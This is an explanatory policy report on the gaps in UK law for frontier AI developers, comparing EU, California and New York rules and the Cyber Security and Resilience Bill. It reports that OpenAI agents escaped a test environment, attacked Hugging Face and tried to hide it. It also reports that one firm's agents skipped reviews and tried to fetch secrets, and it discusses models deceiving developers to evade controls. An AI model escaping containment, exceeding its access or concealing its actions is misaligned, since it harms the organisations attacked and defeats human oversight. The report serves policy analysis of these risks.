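# Gaps in UK AI law and whether cybersecurity law can fill them for now

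## How the UK came to regulate AI without an AI Act

The United Kingdom has no Act of Parliament on artificial intelligence, whereas the European Union adopted an AI Act in 2024. Britain relies on existing laws that apply according to what an AI system does. Data protection law applies when the system handles personal data, for example, and equality law applies when it helps an employer choose whom to hire. A government institute also tests the most capable models, but only when the companies that develop them agree. Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for those companies, but had introduced no bill to do so by early December 2026. Parliament has meanwhile begun to write provisions on AI into a cyber security bill, and people who agree that the law has gaps disagree about whether to use that bill to fill them.

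*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A *developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains an AI model. An *operator* is an organisation that runs a service and may use AI in it. If a water company buys an AI system to monitor its pumps, the water company is the operator and the firm that trained the system's model is the developer. British law applies far more readily to operators than to developers, and much of the later argument depends on that difference.

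An Act of Parliament is *primary legislation*. A bill becomes an Act once the Commons and the Lords have passed it and the monarch has given Royal Assent. *Secondary legislation* consists of the detailed rules that ministers make under powers granted by an Act. Parliament can normally approve or reject these rules but cannot amend them, so they are quicker to make. They cannot go beyond what the parent Act allows. The British approach to AI starts with a white paper, which announces a policy but is not legally binding.

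### The white paper of 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its white paper on AI in March 2023. In the announcement, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, ministers said a patchwork of legal regimes confused businesses and cost them money, but they promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation" and declined to create a single AI regulator. Instead, existing regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority, would each decide how to approach AI in their own field.

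Five principles were meant to keep these separate efforts consistent, and Thomas (2024), in *UK Gov*, reproduces the government's list. An AI system should be safe, secure and robust. People should be able to find out that a system is in use and how it reaches its results, to the extent the context requires. The system should treat people fairly, someone should be accountable for what it does, and anyone it harms should be able to challenge the outcome and have it put right.

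Under the fairness principle, for example, the Equality and Human Rights Commission would decide what fairness requires of an employer who uses AI to sift job applicants, and would enforce that decision, if at all, through existing equality law. The principle gave the Commission no new powers and did not oblige it to act. The UK government's guidance *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), published in February 2024, describes the principles as voluntary and leaves how to consider them "ultimately at regulators' discretion". Ashley Williams, a technology lawyer at Mishcon de Reya quoted by Sims in *Security Matters* magazine, had summed up the white paper as "No new legislation, no new regulator". Williams also thought the five principles were very similar to those the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already had.

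This approach has considerable advantages. A regulator that has spent decades on workplace machinery is better placed than a new AI office to judge a robot on a factory floor, and rules that apply to a use do not have to define AI, which no legislature has found easy. But a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until somebody uses it. Although the Health and Safety Executive can inspect the factory, no sector regulator had the job of inspecting the model's training or deciding whether the finished model was safe to release.

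In the foreword to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its formal response to the white paper consultation, the responsible minister listed "autonomy risks" beside societal harms and misuse, while defending the sector-based approach as agile. To address such risks, the government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 but gave it no legal powers. It renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*; the initials AISI cover both names. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that the institute was needed because developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and because only governments could run evaluations touching national security, which require very sensitive knowledge. AISI's budget is roughly eight times that of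 its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). However, AISI has no right to demand a model from a company, so its testing depends on the developer's consent.

### The bill that did not come

Labour fought the July 2024 general election on a different policy. Its manifesto promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), which argues for regulation from within the party, quotes that pledge back to Labour. The new government repeated the commitment that month in the King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament and sets out the laws ministers plan to pass. Ministers promised only to seek appropriate legislation for the developers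 of the most powerful models, and they named no AI bill.

Legislation looked more likely in January 2025, when ministers replied to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. They agreed that the country needed AI-specific legislation and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). They also committed to giving AISI a legal basis in an Act. Their stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, so a statutory AISI would not necessarily have become a regulator.

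The consultation had still not appeared by September 2025, when Liz Kendall was about to replace Peter Kyle as technology secretary. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* listed a manifesto pledge, a King's Speech and a further commitment at London Tech Week in June, none of which had produced a bill. At the Munich Security Conference, Kyle had called a loss of human control over advanced AI "catastrophic". City AM also cited YouGov polling in which nearly four in five Britons supported an AI regulator, so public hostility to regulation does not explain the delay. The newspaper pointed to the government's wish to promote Britain as a place for innovation while it put off a politically awkward law. A LabourList article, which was friendlier to the government, blamed competing priorities. Ministers' long fight in Parliament over AI and copyright also helps explain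 the delay. According to law firm commentary on Mondaq, copyright dominated the final exchanges between the two Houses over the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

Another King's Speech opened a new session in May 2026 and gave the government a chance to keep its promise. Ministers offered a Regulating for Growth Bill and the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Cyber Bill), which they had first introduced on 12 November 2025 to extend the security rules for essential services such as energy and water. They offered no bill on frontier AI. On 4 June, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, asked in a short Lords debate what assessment the government had made of the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard, via Parallel Parliament, 2026).

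Malcolm Dowden, a data and technology specialist at Pinsent Masons, observed in the firm's *UK cabinet changes ‘could disrupt cyber security legislation’* that when peers found nothing about AI in a bill, ministers generally answered that the bill was the wrong place to address it, or that regulation by sector would probably work better. Either answer may be sound for a single bill, but when ministers repeat it for one bill after another and introduce no AI bill, AI is left without a bill to regulate it.

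### Burnham's reorganisation

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and soon dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for both AI policy and the Cyber Bill. Responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, under Kanishka Narayan, an AI minister with a seat in Cabinet. Cyber security went to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that by 22 July peers had raised an urgent question about the disbandment, which put the new administration under pressure to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science.

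James Morris, who heads the cyber think-tank CSBR, warned that the reorganisation could stall the Cyber Bill, and Dowden doubted that there would be continuity in the team responsible for it. Ministers had planned consultations on key parts of the Bill for the summer, its Lords committee stage was due in September, and the timetable for bringing it into force already ran into 2029, according to Pinsent Masons. The reorganisation also left AI and the Bill with different departments, which mattered more as the autumn went on and peers began to press for amendments adding AI provisions to the Bill.

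Narayan's view of developers owed much to the UK's 2023 approach. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked him in committee how the UK manages risk at the stage where companies design and build AI, he replied that government regulates better when it can talk about particular risks, and that developers are already subject to existing regulations, including privacy law, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Privacy law binds developers that train models on personal data, but it was not written with a model's ability to break into computers in mind. That ability alarmed Parliament in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that act towards a goal with limited human direction) had escaped a test environment and attacked a real company. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey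 put the report to Burnham in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers in October as still struggling to agree how far any rules should go and which risks they should address.

Cybersecurity law became the candidate stopgap because the summer's incidents were break-ins to computer systems, and a government bill on computer security, the Cyber Bill, was already before the Lords. The bill also lets ministers extend its scope later through secondary legislation, so a short clause passed in 2026 could allow detailed rules on AI to follow without a second Act.

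### The statement of 30 November 2026

Burnham made his fullest statement on AI on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, though investigators had not identified the attackers. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that he gave no breakdown for this comparison.

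On the longer-term danger, he relied on a letter from AISI, dated the day before, which he had asked the institute to publish. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) was written by Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research. Their central judgement, quoted by Self in *Burnham* (2026) for Politics.co.uk, was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain". They were most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which builds the next, without human involvement. They warned that clear evidence of it might arrive only once it was under way. They also found "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

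Inc. Russia, a Russian-language business outlet, summarised the evidence behind the letter. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from under 1 per cent in February. Each day, the average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents through the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. This can be dangerous even without full automation. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will hand the checking to other models, and an undetected error may affect the next generation. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that many of the figures are the developers' own internal estimates, that Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous process for developing a new model, and that shortages of computing power or training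 data could slow progress.

What Burnham proposed in response was an international agreement. He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI under Britain's presidency in 2027, built on four guardrails that 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
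2. Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would be legal duties on developers if Parliament enacted them, but on 30 November they were requests. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. AISI planned to publish draft industry standards within weeks, and Inc. Russia described these standards as voluntary. Burnham had consulted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, two days earlier. Amodei had gone further in a November essay that proposed principles for AI legislation, including audits and independent evaluators, as IBTimes UK reported.

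Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. This may repair some of the division between departments that he created in July. He admitted to MPs that he had needed some persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, but was now "extremely relieved" that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

The firm legislative commitment was to the Cyber Bill, which 10 Downing Street said the government would pass. It also said the government would table an amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services as well. Neither that release nor Self's report of the session mentions an AI bill. Burnham's letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), and the official transcript are the sources to check for what he did or did not promise. Two days later, Business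 Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) described a policy of seeking international agreement first and introducing dedicated domestic legislation afterwards.

That sequence could take a long time. The Manchester summit is set for 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not treaties. Donald Trump, whose country is home to most of the leading developers, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The lawyers on Mondaq do not expect another King's Speech before late 2027, but ministers can introduce a bill in the middle of a session without waiting for one.

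## What UK law does not require of frontier AI developers

Until ministers introduce a bill on frontier AI, a developer can release its most capable model in Britain without owing any legal duty that arises from how dangerous the model is. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Most of the ten correspond to duties that a statute could place on developers:

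1. assess catastrophic risks and publish the results;
2. submit a model to outside testing before release;
3. protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft;
4. report serious incidents and near misses, meaning events that could have caused a reportable incident but did not;
5. control risky use of a model inside the company before release;
6. obey an official order to withhold or withdraw a model;
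7. compensate people whom the model harms.

No UK statute imposes any of these specifically on frontier developers, although older laws cover a few of them indirectly. Parliament came closest in section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. The section places no duties on developers until ministers use this power. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that they had not done so by 12 October.

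Laws in the EU, California and New York go further than UK law. The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) are presumed to fall into this category. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and will apply from 1 January 2027.

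Britain has voluntary promises from frontier AI developers instead. At a summit that the UK and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among them, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below its thresholds. The promises have no legal force, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the document as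 not enacted. A company that breaks them risks bad publicity and pressure from ministers.

### Risk assessment and outside testing

California's law turns the first of the Seoul promises into a legal duty. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

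In California, a developer that ignores its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Britain imposes no such penalty. But the Californian developer writes the framework, including the thresholds, and so decides how much risk is too much. The first gap on the MPs' list, the lack of a definition of acceptable harm, therefore exists in California as well. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

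No UK law requires developers to let outsiders test their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (Computer Weekly, 2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give AISI that access. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, officials answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and the minister replied that expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That answer poorly addresses testing before release, when nobody outside the company is using the model yet.

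AISI's access became uncertain again in 2026. Anthropic reportedly withheld a model in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had also blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new frontier models. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government had spent several weeks in talks with the companies and the US government to retain access. The talks ran from a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. By then, AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

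A statutory right of access would have given AISI a legal claim against the companies, but it could not have lifted an American prohibition. If the two governments' demands conflicted, a developer would probably obey its own government, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is that of the US. The Seoul text allows for this, since it suggests that outside evaluations might come from independent evaluators, a company's "home government" or bodies which that government considers appropriate.

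The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The Commission can also demand access and run its own evaluation. California requires large developers only to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, so a developer can lawfully report that it used none.

### Model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Breaking into a computer to copy files is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but no UK statute requires the developer to make the theft difficult. Data protection law requires companies to secure personal data, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, but this duty does not cover weights that contain no personal data, even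 if they could be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to invest in cyber security and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. The EU requires adequate cyber security for both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. In California, a large developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights and then do what it has described. But a Californian developer has to report a theft of weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, which may happen months after the model is stolen.

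### Incidents and near misses

UK data protection law requires the organisation responsible for personal data to report a serious breach of that data to the regulator within 72 hours. If a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's patient records, the hospital would have to report the breach. The developer might not have to report anything, even though it would know far more about why the agent did it. The duty does not cover incidents that expose no personal data.

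Near misses are even harder to learn about. In *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC, Miller described what his firm HelmGuard found when it began monitoring its own AI agents. They had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and pulled in unapproved outside software. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the firm's defences stopped it. Miller has a commercial interest in the subject, but the example is useful because nothing was lost. HelmGuard therefore had no incident to report, and anyone running similar agents would have learned of the danger only because Miller chose to write about it.

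Narayan said in October that the government was considering how near misses could be identified and reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. She also thought any reporting duty might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services. Polo spoke before the government tabled its clause on AI agents later that month.

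Foreign reporting duties are stricter than the UK's, but they cover less than they appear to. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", New York will allow 72 hours, and California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires that someone has been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has come about, so a break-in that cost a company a few million dollars but injured nobody would usually not count. The only kind of near miss California's law covers is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report that even if no harm follows.

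Governments can also learn about problems from developers' employees. According to the Society for Computers & Law, former staff told the MPs that commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage people from raising concerns. Under SB 53, a developer may not stop staff who handle safety incidents from warning California's Attorney General or a federal authority, or retaliate against them for doing so.

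### Use inside the company

Before releasing a model, a developer may use it for months to write code, run experiments or help train the next model. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, escaped during an internal evaluation and, according to Rough, tried to conceal what they had done. Regulation at the point of use does not cover models before release, but the Seoul signatories did agree to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

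SB 53 specifically requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that this widens what developers must do to comply. Developers must also send a summary of any assessment of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The EU Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far the Act covers a model that a company keeps to itself.

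A UK duty on internal use would also be hard to enforce against most firms that train advanced models, because they have their headquarters in the United States or China, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. It would be easier to enforce against Google DeepMind, which is based in London, than against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents of the summer.

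### Stop orders and compensation

Nobody in the British government can order a developer to withhold or withdraw a model because it is dangerous. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, which might take a model off the market, but it could not do so on the ground that the model helps people build weapons. In October, Narayan advised developers, "If you can’t adequately control the risks, do not release the system," according to ITPro. Developers do sometimes hold back voluntarily. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, the Associated Press reported, but Anthropic chose the length of that delay and can shorten it.

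Some peers have proposed "kill switch" amendments to the Cyber Bill. These would let the Secretary of State, as a last resort, direct the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life, according to law firm commentary on Mondaq (2026). The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling BBC News that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is true of an attacker abroad, but it is less persuasive about a British company that runs its customer accounts through a hosted model, because a minister with the necessary power could make the developer switch that service off in the UK. The European Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU market.

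An order to withdraw comes too late for an *open-weight* model, one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, because no government can recall weights that people have already copied. Only an order to withhold the model, made before release, would work.

Existing law comes closest to imposing a duty on developers to pay compensation. A person harmed by a model can sue the developer for negligence, but must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the loss. This will be hard to prove when most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it is unclear whether software supplied over the internet counts as a product, a question that falls within the Law Commission's work on liability. The Act also does not cover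 damage to business property. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises how much freedom developers have to pass liability by contract to the organisations that deploy their systems.

The EU has revised its product liability rules to treat software as a product, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. California's AI law, SB 53, does less for victims because only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and none of the money is set aside for people the model has harmed.

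This was the position in early December 2026:

| Duty | UK statute binding developers | Voluntary commitment | Legal cost of a breach in the UK | Nearest foreign duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and publish catastrophic risks | None | Seoul: publish a framework and set thresholds | None | California: published framework and assessment summaries. EU: assessment and mitigation |
| Outside testing before release | None | Bletchley: access before release | None | EU: mandatory evaluation, and the Commission can run its own |
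| Protect model weights | None, except for personal data | Seoul: invest in security for unreleased weights | None, unless personal data is exposed | EU: adequate cyber security. California: follow the published practices |
| Report incidents and near misses | None, except for personal data breaches | No specific promise at Seoul | None, unless personal data is involved | EU: without undue delay. California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours, from 2027 |
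| Control internal use | None | Seoul: assess risks before and during training, as appropriate | None | California: framework, and regular summaries to a state agency |
| Obey a stop order | None on safety grounds | Seoul: do not deploy above the company's own thresholds | None | EU: restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Compensate those harmed | General law only | None | Damages, if the claimant can prove the case | EU: product liability covering software |

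### How far foreign law protects people in Britain

Most leading developers are American companies that also sell in Europe, so one could argue that the UK need not legislate because the EU, California and New York already have. This is a good argument for some of the duties, because developers do not usually train a separate model for the UK. If a company hardens its servers to satisfy the European Commission, it protects the same weights that serve its British customers. Safeguards that it trains into a model for Europe will generally be present in the UK too.

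Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 requires developers to publish their risk summaries, while the EU Act requires disclosure directly to regulators. AISI can therefore read what developers publish for California. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no geographical limit, so an honest assessment should count deaths in the UK the same as deaths in California. However, developers may remove details from what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own security or US national security.

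The argument is much weaker where protection depends on an official receiving information. Incident reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. These reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual reports due from 2027 will give only anonymised totals. Under the 24-hour rule, a developer must warn whichever authority is appropriate to the incident. It might choose a British one for a danger in Britain, but British officials would have no right to the warning. Serious incident reports under the EU Act go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the member states, which no longer include the UK. SB 53 would also not protect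 an employee at a Californian developer who reported concerns to AISI.

The EU's powers to intervene also stop at its border. If the Commission made a developer withdraw a model from the EU, the company could still sell it in Britain. A developer can also avoid the EU's duties by keeping a model out of the EU. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith presents the delays as a drawback of regulation. But if both figures describe the same set of releases, developers released at least 4 per cent of the models in Britain without delay while delaying or withholding them in the EU. The EU Act's duties would not have applied to those models when British users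 got them, unless the developer had placed them on the EU market in some other way.

Parliament also has no control over how long these laws last or how strictly they are enforced. SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict, so Congress could remove Britain's main source of published risk assessments. California's $1 million penalty is small, at 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large and far less for the biggest companies. If a developer's breach of the law harmed people in Britain, California's Attorney General would decide whether to sue.

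## How the UK's cybersecurity rules for essential services work

Operators of essential services in Britain, unlike frontier AI developers, already have binding security duties. These duties come from the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which came into force on 10 May 2018 (*Keeling Schedule for the Network and Information Systems Regulations*, 2020). A water company, for example, must protect the computer systems that its supply depends on and report serious incidents to a regulator, which can inspect the company and fine it. The case for using cybersecurity law as a stopgap depends on how far these powers, or the wider ones in the Cyber Bill, could apply to companies that train AI models.

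Ministers made the Regulations to carry out an EU directive, using a power they lost when Britain left the EU. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) explain that the government now has no suitable power to update the rules, so it needs an Act of Parliament to do so. The Cyber Bill would rewrite parts of the Regulations and let ministers make further changes through secondary legislation.

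The definitions and thresholds are in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the text as introduced on 12 November 2025. UK Parliament's official list of the Bill's stages, also titled *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, shows that MPs passed it on 16 June 2026 and peers began their committee debates on 1 September. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* put it at report stage, the next step in the Lords, later that month. On 30 November the government was still promising to pass it. Both Houses can amend a bill as it goes through, so the exact wording of a definition or threshold may have changed since the November 2025 text and is worth checking against the latest print.

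### Who the rules cover

The Regulations now in force cover two groups. *Operators of essential services* work in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, which includes internet exchange points and domain name system providers. *Relevant digital service providers* run online marketplaces, search engines or cloud computing services. The Regulations exempt small digital providers and do not cover most of the economy, including the food sector, which ministers have also left out of the Bill.

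The Bill would add three kinds of organisation, each above a certain size:

- A data centre would enter the scope of the rules if the maximum electrical power available to its IT equipment is at least 1 megawatt. The threshold rises to 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre solely to provide IT services for its own business.
- A managed service provider, meaning a firm that looks after other organisations' IT systems, would enter if it is at least medium-sized. The explanatory notes put this at 50 or more employees and a turnover or balance sheet above €10 million.
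- A large load controller, meaning a firm that remotely adjusts the electricity use of appliances such as car chargers and home batteries, would enter if it can control at least 300 megawatts.

Managed service providers are on the list because an attacker who breaks into one may reach all its customers. In 2024, attackers broke into a firm that ran payroll for the Ministry of Defence and exposed the records of more than 270,000 serving and former military personnel. In the Commons committee in February 2026, the minister cited an attack on Collins Aerospace that had halted check-in at major European airports, and said nobody currently regulated managed service providers for cyber security (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026)).

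Regulators could also designate individual companies as *critical suppliers*. The government factsheet *Summary of the Bill*, updated on 30 June 2026, gives the example of a pathology company that served the NHS. A cyberattack on the company in June 2024 led hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. The Regulations placed duties on the hospitals but not the company. There is no minimum size for a critical supplier. Narayan told the committee that size is not "a complete or perfect proxy" for risk, and that these provisions would let regulators reach smaller firms (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026)).

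The Bill applies to companies that provide these services in the UK, whether or not they are established there. A digital or managed service provider with its principal office abroad would have to nominate a UK representative within three months of becoming subject to it. Being based abroad would not exempt a frontier developer, but it would make enforcement harder.

### The security duty

A regulated organisation must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the network and information systems it relies on to provide its service. For a water company, those systems include pump controls, water quality monitors, customer billing and the software that connects them. The organisation decides which measures its risks require, as the Regulations do not prescribe particular ones, such as a type of firewall. The regulator judges whether the organisation has done enough.

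The Regulations require a company to prepare not only for hacking but also for power cuts, equipment failure and human error that could disable the systems behind its service. The government calls this an "all-hazards" approach. A water company that lets an AI model recommend pump settings therefore has to consider what happens if the model is wrong or unavailable, even when no attacker is involved. It could, for example, give the model access to sensor readings but not to the controls, or keep staff who can run the pumps without it.

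Digital providers must currently limit the effect of incidents in order to keep their services running. Clause 8 of the Bill would instead require them to prevent and minimise the impact of incidents on the security of their systems. For example, a thief who copies a cloud provider's files without interrupting the service has still harmed its security. Managed service providers would have a similar duty, and would have to take account of the "state of the art", meaning the current level of technology. Ministers plan to set out in regulations what this requires in practice.

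### When an organisation must report an incident

Operators currently have to report an incident only if it significantly disrupts their service, and they must do so within 72 hours of learning of it. A hospital does not have to report attackers who have broken into its network but have not yet locked any files. Regulators received only 22 reports in 2021, although the press covered several high-profile incidents that operators had not reported to regulators in the detail the law requires.

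The Bill widens the definition of an incident from an event that has an actual adverse effect on the security of a system to one "having, or capable of having" an adverse effect on its operation or security. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed narrowing "capable of having" to "likely to have", according to a list of amendments published by UK Parliament. But her change would make less difference than it appears to, because an operator of an essential service does not have to report everything that meets the definition. It must report an incident only if both of these are true:

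1. the incident has affected, or is affecting, the operation or security of systems the operator relies on to provide the service;
2. its impact in the UK has been significant, or is likely to be.

The operator judges significance by the disruption, the number of users affected, how long the incident lasts, how large an area it covers and whether it compromises users' data. Under the Bill, hackers waiting inside the hospital's network would meet both conditions, because they have already compromised its security and are likely to do serious harm. An attack that the hospital's defences kept out of the network would generally meet neither. The Bill would therefore cover many incidents that have not yet disrupted anything, but few true near misses.

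Unlike operators of other essential services, data centre operators would have to report an incident that "could have had" a significant impact, even if it had none. If an intruder gained access to the cooling controls of a large data centre and staff removed the intruder before anything was changed, the operator would probably have to report it. A water company probably would not have to report a similar intrusion into its pump controls. The Bill thus contains a workable model for reporting near misses, but applies it only to data centres.

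The operator would send an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a reportable incident. It would need to include only the operator's name, the service affected and brief details. A full notification would follow within 72 hours of the operator becoming aware, covering the incident's timing, nature and impact, and whether an incident at another regulated company caused it, so far as the operator knows. Both would go to the regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations respond to attacks. Data centres, digital providers and managed service providers would also have to warn customers probably affected by the incident.

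Regulators could share what they learn with other regulated companies to prevent similar incidents, as long as they leave out confidential information. This might be more valuable than the fines, because a weakness in one hospital's systems often exists in many others. The centre could also alert its counterparts abroad. In October 2026 the government said it would limit such sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

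### Regulators, inspections and fines

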